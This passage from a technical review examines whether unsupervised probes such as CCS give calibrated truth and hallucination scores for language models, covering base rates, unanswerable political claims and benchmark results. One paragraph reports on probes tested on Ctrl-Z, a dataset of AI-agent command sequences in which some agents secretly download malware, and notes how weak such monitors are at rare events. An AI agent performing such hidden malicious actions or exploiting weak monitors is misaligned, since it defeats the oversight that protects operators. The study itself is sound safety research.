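On LIAR, most of these methods would therefore give confidence scores for political leaning, even though the prompt asks about facts. Leaning and correctness are uncorrelated there, so Platt scaling with correctness labels would pull the scores towards the base rate, as in the "Banana" and "Shed" example. A user without labels would see confident answers to a factual question, with no sign that they reflected political leaning.

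### Training sets with almost no false statements

Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of the base rate by varying the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. Each item was now a single solution, and the methods had to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones in the test set.

CCS and PCA did significantly worse than on balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, as expected from the argument about subtracting the means. But when all were incorrect, both methods did about as well or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. The variance due to truth, $4q(1-q)d^2$, is zero in both cases, so the simple model cannot explain the difference.

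One possible explanation is that truth does not shift every pair by the same amount. Some wrong solutions contain blatant mistakes and others subtle ones, and the model may represent the blatant ones as more clearly false. Subtracting the mean removes the average shift but leaves this variation along the truth direction, which could be enough to find the direction. If correct solutions vary less in how clearly right they look, the direction could not be found from them in the same way. The paper does not test this explanation.

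The result also concerns only ranking. Even if the direction still separates true statements from false ones, subtracting the means of an unbalanced dataset puts the threshold in the wrong place, so the good AUROC does not imply accurate answers or calibrated scores.

The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, is closer to a real use. Each item is a sequence of ten commands that an AI agent ran on a computer. In the safe sequences the agent carried out its task, and in the malicious ones it also downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. Canavan and colleagues used 3,438 sequences and trained on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use the training set, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

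In a post about the study, Canavan and colleagues say that the unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced Ctrl-Z data because of other prominent features, such as answer length. The dataset could also make detection easier than it should be, because 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one command from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones do. A probe could classify some of these safe sequences correctly from the weaker model's style, without detecting malice.

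Even the best of these probes would need its scores corrected for rare events. If its scores followed two Gaussians of equal width with an AUROC of 0.87, a threshold that caught half of the malicious sequences would also flag about 5.6% of the safe ones. In balanced data, 90% of the flagged sequences would be malicious, but that share would fall to about 8% if only one sequence in 100 were malicious.

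Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, to label the training data roughly, then resampling the data to make them more balanced. They add that this could fail where another feature is more prominent than truth, because the rough labels would follow that feature too. They did not test the proposal.

### Questions without a settled answer

Burns and colleagues designed CCS for clear-cut questions and left other kinds to future work, but users will ask other kinds too. Some questions have an answer that the language model has not learned. Calibration still has its usual meaning for these. If the model can do no better than chance, the score should be near 0.5, because half of its answers will be right. Other questions, such as whether a right to bear arms is a fundamental liberty, have no agreed answer. The Brier score and ECE are undefined for these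 because there is no outcome to compare the score with, and asking for 0.5 is a convention for expressing the absence of an answer.

Because the CCS loss favours confident scores, it penalises a score of 0.5 in both cases. It penalises a pair even more if both texts score close to zero, which would be a way to indicate that neither is true. On a question without an answer, the probe can reach certainty only by following some feature other than truth, and doing so lowers the loss exactly as much as following the truth does on an answerable question.

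Adding such questions can also make the scores for the other questions less reliable. Suppose half of the training pairs are about maths and half about politics. A probe that called every maths solution true and every political claim false would give each pair confident, opposite scores, so its loss would be close to zero. According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, this is one of the arbitrary rules that satisfy the loss. Subtracting the means does not remove it, because the two halves are equal in size.

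Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of mixture on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They combined GSM8K solutions with claims typical of liberal or conservative views, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect solutions very low, and political claims in between.

They measured AUROC on the maths solutions, and also how confident each method was on maths compared with politics. With $G$ for the maths scores, $P$ for the political scores, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their means,

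$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

This approaches 1 if the political scores cluster tightly around the middle of the maths scores, and equals 0.5 if both groups have the same distribution. It falls towards 0 if the political scores vary much more than the maths scores or lie far from them. Multiplying all scores by a constant does not change it, so it suits probes whose scale is arbitrary.

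Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two groups have the same mean, a relative confidence of 60% only requires the standard deviation of the political scores to be 82% of that of the maths scores. A ratio of one fifth would give a relative confidence of 96%.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the maths solutions from the political claims, which its loss allows. One ensemble of principal components ranked the maths solutions poorly. Bootstrapped prompting ranked them well but was overconfident about politics, eventually labelling all the liberal answers as correct. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* had earlier reported that, on ordinary benchmarks, bootstrapping combined with a check for logical consistency recovered 83% to 100%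 of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. High accuracy on answerable questions therefore did not predict how the method would behave on unanswerable ones.

Maths solutions and political claims look very different, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this made it easy for some methods to split the data by source. In a more realistic mixture, answerable and unanswerable questions would be on the same subject, and CCS might not separate them as well. The bootstrapped prompts do not depend on this split, but they still treated political claims as facts. The experiment also did not test how the methods handle factual questions that the model cannot answer, since its only unanswerable questions were claims with no agreed answer.

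Platt scaling cannot repair the scores, because it gives equal scores the same correction. Suppose a maths solution and a political claim both score 0.95, and such solutions are correct 95% of the time. A correction fitted to an equal mixture of the two, with 0.5 as the target for political claims, would return about 0.73 for both, which is too low for the solution and too high for the claim. The supervised probe that Canavan and colleagues used as a ceiling had the same target of 0.5 for political claims but could use the whole hidden state. It kept the political claims' scores near the middle while still ranking the maths solutions well. Training it this way required someone to mark in advance which questions had no answer.

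## Telling true answers from hallucinations

Tao and colleagues hoped that calibrated CCS scores would show users when a language model is hallucinating, by which they mean producing output that contains incorrect assertions, made-up facts or partly true statements. They start from the hypothesis that models represent the truth in their hidden states but do not always output it. This is right for some hallucinations, but in others the model has no right answer to represent, so no probe can recover one.

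### Two kinds of hallucination

A model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" even though its hidden states represent Canberra as the capital. This could happen because the prompt was full of other wrong answers or because the mistake is common in the training text. A probe that tracks truth could then give "Sydney" a low score. The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues are an artificial example of this, and CCS ranked their answers moderately well.

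A model may also never have learned the answer. Asked where an obscure person was born, it will often name a plausible city. Its hidden states then don't contain the right city, and can show at most that the model is guessing. If such guesses are right 5% of the time, the best possible confidence score for them is 0.05. But a truth probe may well give about 0.5 when neither "correct" nor "incorrect" fits the model's knowledge. Without labels, we can't tell that a score of 0.5 on these questions corresponds to 5% accuracy.

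Some wrong answers resemble correct ones in the model's internal activity. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, contrast two completions. "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" may produce "Portland", a guess with little connection to the name. "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may produce "Chicago", because Obama and Chicago often occur together in the training text. To separate the two, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if blocking changed the predictions by more than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise.

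Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues used labels to train probes to tell correct answers from each kind of hallucination. The values are AUROC scores.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
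| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only incidentally whether its answer is true. The probes still beat chance on associated hallucinations, so the hidden states contain slightly more information about truth than recall alone would provide. The study covers only short factual completions, and its categories don't show whether the model also represents the correct answer, "Honolulu", when it writes "Chicago".

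A mix of associated and unassociated hallucinations can make a detector look much better than it is. A probe that perfectly separated unassociated hallucinations from all other answers, but could not tell associated hallucinations from facts, would have an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama's answers. Only 71% of the answers in its top group, which would contain both facts and associated hallucinations, would be right, so a calibrated version could never give any answer a confidence above 0.71.

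### From a written answer to a contrast pair

CCS needs two opposite texts, and a model's answer to an open question is only one. The usual solution is to ask whether the answer is correct:

1. Ask the model the question and keep its answer, for example "Sydney".
2. Write a new prompt that contains the question, the proposed answer and the words "Is this answer correct?"
3. Make one copy that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and run both through the model.
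4. Compute the raw score from the two hidden states, as for any other contrast pair.

The raw score is now meant to be the probability that the proposed answer is right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar format, with a question and a claim followed by "I think this Claim is" and then "True" or "False".

This conversion has two side effects. The share of "Yes" answers becomes the model's accuracy, which can be anything from a few percent to nearly 100%, so CCS will usually face the threshold problem caused by unequal base rates. CCS also checks each proposed answer only against its own negation, so it can give "Sydney" 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.9 without penalty, although at most one of them is the capital.

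Tao and colleagues proposed using CCS to tell true answers from hallucinations but did not test it for this purpose. Their datasets covered only sentiment and questions about a passage. They used DeBERTa, an encoder, for classification, so it generated no answers that could contain hallucinations.

### CCS on misleading answers

Wen and colleagues ran CCS on two tasks that are closer to hallucination detection. In TruthfulQA, the probe had to classify proposed answers to questions that invite misconceptions. In GSM8K, it had to classify language models' solutions to grade-school maths problems, where a solution counted as correct only if its intermediate steps were also correct. A third task, Alpaca, was to judge which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues trained linear CCS probes with the original settings and reported the best accuracy over all layers and both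 orientations. A user without labels could not have identified the layer and orientation that gave this accuracy.

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) is also unsupervised. It searches for a set of labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the language model can infer each label from the other labelled examples. It also forbids simple contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one maths problem correct. The model then learns from these labels.

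| Task | CCS, best layer and orientation | ICM | Same model trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The labels in the last column are the benchmark's own for TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and crowdsourced human judgments for Alpaca.

On TruthfulQA, ICM and training on labels both reached over 90% accuracy, so the model can evidently separate most right answers from wrong ones, a distinction that CCS missed. On GSM8K, even training on labels reached only 78%, so part of the gap to perfect accuracy there is probably due to the 8-billion-parameter model's limited ability at maths.

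The comparison is somewhat uneven because ICM fine-tunes or prompts the whole language model, while CCS trains a single linear layer on top of it. Wen and colleagues also can't rule out that the benchmarks were in the model's training data, although this would help CCS too. A further test suggests why CCS fell behind. When they removed ICM's ban on contradictions, its results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, and they credit most of its success to mutual predictability. CCS lacks this and relies on consistency and confidence alone. Consistency was still crucial to ICM on Alpaca, where without the ban it almost always gave every example the same label.

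Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects the sun with quality. ICM also produces labels rather than calibrated probabilities, so its accuracy alone does not give a confidence score.

### Hallucination benchmarks

Several groups have used CCS as a baseline for detecting a language model's own wrong answers. They report only AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank answers but not whether the scores are calibrated.

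*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) tested contrast-consistent search on Llama-2-7b-chat, counting an answer as truthful if its automatically measured similarity to a reference answer was high enough. Later tests appear in *OpenHalDet*, *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) and *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026). TriviaQA contains factual questions, and CoQA contains conversations about a passage.

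| AUROC of CCS | Language model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | – |
| *OpenHalDet* | Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* | Qwen3-8B | – | 0.58 | 0.55 | – |
| *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.78 | 0.69 | – |
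| *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* | Qwen3-8B | 0.67 | 0.59 | – | 0.58 |

Most of these values are around 0.6, though CCS reached 0.78 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. Three groups tested Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and got 0.58, 0.59 and 0.66, so prompts, grading and training details alone can change the result by several points. All of them also had little reason to tune CCS, because they were comparing it with their own methods or running it as one of many baselines.

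*OpenHalDet* is the broadest of these tests, with 17 datasets. On Qwen3-8B, CCS averaged 0.60 and scored below 0.53 on seven of the datasets, even though labels were used to decide which end of its scale meant "true". SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers, averaged 0.76. CCS beat SAPLMA on three datasets, most clearly on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, where it scored 0.77 to SAPLMA's 0.68.

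The best CCS result in *OpenHalDet*, 0.83 on HotpotQA, is weak evidence because the test set may have been very small. The four comparable HotpotQA scores published for this model (82.81, 95.31, 57.81 and 59.38) are all multiples of 1/64 when written as fractions. That would happen if the test set had only eight right and eight wrong answers, and the 0.83 would then have a standard error of about 0.11.

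A simpler score often does better than CCS. Du and colleagues also measured perplexity, which reflects how improbable the words of an answer are under the model that wrote it. With Llama-2, perplexity had a higher AUROC than CCS on three of their four datasets, including TriviaQA, where it scored 0.72 and CCS scored 0.61. On TruthfulQA, perplexity scored 0.57 and CCS 0.61. Perplexity should be weakest there, because a model is likely to assign high probability to popular misconceptions. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) also reports that CCS mostly did worse than asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a statement was right.

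Part of the weakness comes from the training data. Du and colleagues first trained their CCS baseline on answers written by people. When they retrained it on the model's own answers, its AUROC on Llama-2 rose from 0.61 to 0.68 on TruthfulQA and from 0.75 to 0.80 on TyDiQA-GP, a reading-comprehension dataset, but stayed at chance on CoQA. Their own method, HaloScope, finds the directions in which the hidden states of unlabelled answers vary most, uses each answer's position along them to sort the answers into probably true and probably false, and trains a classifier on the result. It reached 0.79 on TruthfulQA, close to the 0.81 of a classifier trained on labels, but Du and colleagues chose its layer and other settings on 100 validation questions, which appears to require labels. In *OpenHalDet*, with another model, HaloScope averaged 0.59, slightly below CCS.

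The most encouraging result for CCS comes from transforming the hidden states first. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* presents a way to learn this transformation using agreement between a model's answers. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the AUROC of CCS from 0.59 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and from 0.58 to 0.90 on GSM8K, where CCS matched a supervised probe on the same transformed states. This suggests that CCS fails on ordinary hidden states because correctness is not prominent enough in them, which fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that CCS is pulled towards high variance.

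The way a benchmark is built can also inflate results. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 on MedHallu, a medical dataset, and attributes it to the way the test gives the model prewritten answers. A detector can then succeed by recognising how the false answers were written. A confidence score needs to be tested on mistakes the model made itself.

### Probes trained on correctness

Probes trained with labels can get more out of the hidden states. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a linear probe to use the hidden state at the last token before the answer to predict whether the answer will be right. For training, they used 10,000 TriviaQA questions, had a larger language model grade the answers, and checked 700 of the grades by hand. The table compares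 the probe's ECE with that of the confidence that Qwen3-14B states in words.

| Dataset | Answers that were right | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (like the training data) | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The scale transferred well between sets of factual questions, even though the model's accuracy on them differed greatly. It did not transfer to MATH-500, a set of maths problems, where the probe still ranked answers usefully but its probabilities were inaccurate. The SimpleQA result is also weaker than it looks, because the average gap between score and accuracy (ECE), 7.5 points, is larger than the accuracy itself, and a constant score equal to that accuracy, 0.066, would have had an ECE of zero.

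Xi and colleagues then found that the probe could hardly pick the right answer out of several attempts at the same question. Its AUROC among such attempts was 0.65, and choosing the attempt with the highest score worked about as well as taking a majority vote. The probe ranked answers much better overall, with an AUROC of 0.91 on EntityQuestions, because its scores separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The probe is therefore good enough to flag a doubtful answer, but not to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Cheang and colleagues similarly found that recall is easier to detect than truth.

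Many users have no access to a model's hidden states. For them, Xi and colleagues used the probe's scores to retrain the model to state its confidence. This lowered the average ECE of the stated confidence from 0.542 to 0.113 on the three datasets other than TriviaQA.

A related problem arises when a model answers from documents it has been given. An answer can then be a hallucination because the documents do not support it, even if it is true. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) has a second language model read the documents, the question and the finished answer, then trains a logistic regression on that model's averaged hidden states, using 15,090 labelled answers from the RAGTruth dataset. The documents contain the relevant facts, so the probe does not depend on what the second model has memorised.

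With four models as readers, the probe's AUROC on 2,700 test answers was between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same models directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728. The probe's ECE was 0.073 to 0.088 on the whole test set, in which 34.9% of the answers were hallucinated. But for two answer-writing models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time, the F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 fell to about 0.40. If the probe caught 70% of the hallucinations at that F1 score, only 28% of the answers it flagged would be hallucinated. A threshold that suits the pooled data flags too many answers where hallucinations are rare, so the base-rate correction would have to be made before applying the threshold.

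A well-calibrated probe can also miss many errors. Suppose it gives 90 answers a score of 0.9, of which 81 are right, and ten answers a score of 0.1, of which one is right. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but half of the 18 wrong answers have a score of 0.9.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found something similar in maths problems. They sampled many continuations from points along each failed chain of thought to see whether the model could still have reached the right answer. Their label-trained probe was calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, it missed 47% of the wrong answers that another attempt would have fixed, giving them scores of at least 0.5. It also missed 81% of those in which a single step had made the right answer unreachable, and almost the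 same share of failures on problems that the model could not solve from the start.

In maths, the probe performed worst on problems beyond the model's ability, while Cheang and colleagues found that missing knowledge was the easiest case to detect. One possible reason is that a model's hidden states show when it has no memory of a person, whereas a long but mistaken derivation can look like a successful one. Neither study tests this explanation. In the maths experiment, a simple classifier using text features, such as how often the model backtracks, had an AUROC of 0.77, so the hidden states added only four points.

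### Answering or abstaining

How good a score has to be depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and saying "I don't know" scores 0. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering gains on average

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

which is positive only above $p = 0.8$. In general, if a mistake costs $c$ times what a right answer gains, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$.

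If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining scores 0, a miscalibrated probe can lose the user points in two ways. An overconfident probe might give 100 answers a score of 0.95 when only 70 are right. A user who trusts the score expects to gain $95 - 4 \times 5 = 75$ points by giving all of them, but gets $70 - 4 \times 30 = -50$, which is worse than abstaining every time. An underconfident probe might give 100 answers a score of 0.70 when 95 are right, so the user abstains and misses out on 75 points.

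Platt scaling with suitable labels would turn the 0.95 into 0.70. The user would then abstain, which avoids the 50-point loss but also gives up the 70 right answers. The user can gain points only if the score separates those answers from the 30 wrong ones, and an increasing correction cannot improve the ranking. The next table shows how much the ranking is worth for a model that is right 70% of the time, assuming perfectly calibrated scores and, as in the earlier examples, two Gaussian groups of equal width.

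| AUROC | Answers given, out of 100 | Share of those that are right | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 82% | 1 |
| 0.76 | 38 | 88% | 16 |
| 0.88 | 52 | 93% | 34 |
| 1.00 | 70 | 100% | 70 |

*OpenHalDet* reports average AUROCs of 0.60 for CCS and 0.76 for the label-trained SAPLMA. At 0.60, even with ideal calibration, the user would abstain on 92 questions out of 100 and be hardly better off than if they had never asked. The hypothetical probe that detects only recall has an AUROC of 0.92, but it would be useless with these penalties because its best group of answers is right only 71% of the time. AUROC is therefore only a rough guide. A probe is useful here only if some group of answers is right more than 80% of the time and the probe's scores separate that group from the rest.

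In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) studied how to act automatically on answers that score above a threshold and send the rest to a human reviewer. They trained a linear probe on the last hidden state of a 2-billion-parameter model and tested it on 10,705 answers, 81% of which were right. The self-score is the confidence the model states with its answer.

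| Confidence score | ECE | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.134 |
| Self-score | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Constant, equal to the average accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The self-score has a far better ECE than the probe and a slightly better Brier score, but it is nearly useless for deciding what to automate. It took only eight different values, and almost every answer, right or wrong, passed a threshold of 0.5. The probe had an AUROC of about 0.88. At the same threshold, it passed 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it passed were right. If each right answer passed earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 4, the probe scores about 49 points per 100 questions and the self-score about 10.

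The probe's high ECE comes from underconfidence. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers it scored below 0.5 were right. If a correction removed all calibration error, the probe's Brier score would fall to about 0.09, but the self-score's Brier score could not fall below about 0.14 because its resolution is low.

Alves and Vermeersch avoid the problem of scale by using labelled answers to choose a threshold at which the accepted answers reach a target accuracy. A user making a single fixed decision needs no other calibration. A calibrated probability is worth the extra effort when the seriousness of a mistake varies from question to question, because the threshold must then vary too. Their results come from one small model and almost entirely from SQuAD, where the answer is in a given passage. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions in the test set, the probe's AUROC was only 0.62,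 with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.70.

### Conditions for separation

A CCS score can separate true answers from hallucinations if the model represents the right answer, the probe tracks truth, the raw score ranks answers well, and its scale has been set using labels from similar data. Researchers can check each condition with a labelled sample.

A supervised probe, or a prompt with many labelled examples, shows whether the model contains the information at all. If neither does much better than chance, CCS is unlikely to. If they do well and CCS does not, as on TruthfulQA in the tests by Wen and colleagues, the CCS probe has probably found a different feature. For factual questions, an obvious candidate is the subject's popularity. In the data of Cheang and colleagues, the number of visits to a person's Wikipedia page distinguished right answers from unassociated hallucinations about as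 well as the answer's probability did, but neither helped with associated hallucinations. Associated hallucinations are most common for well-known subjects, so measuring AUROC separately on those subjects would show whether a probe offers anything more than popularity does.

The easiest way to check the scale is to test it where it will be used. If a user labels 20 answers with scores near 0.95 and accepts the scale only if at least 18 are right, the scale will pass about 4% of the time if the true accuracy is 70% and about 92% of the time if it is 95%. Checking scores close to the threshold takes more labels. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 80% from one of 70% requires roughly 110 labelled answers, which must come from the kind of question the user intends to use the score for.
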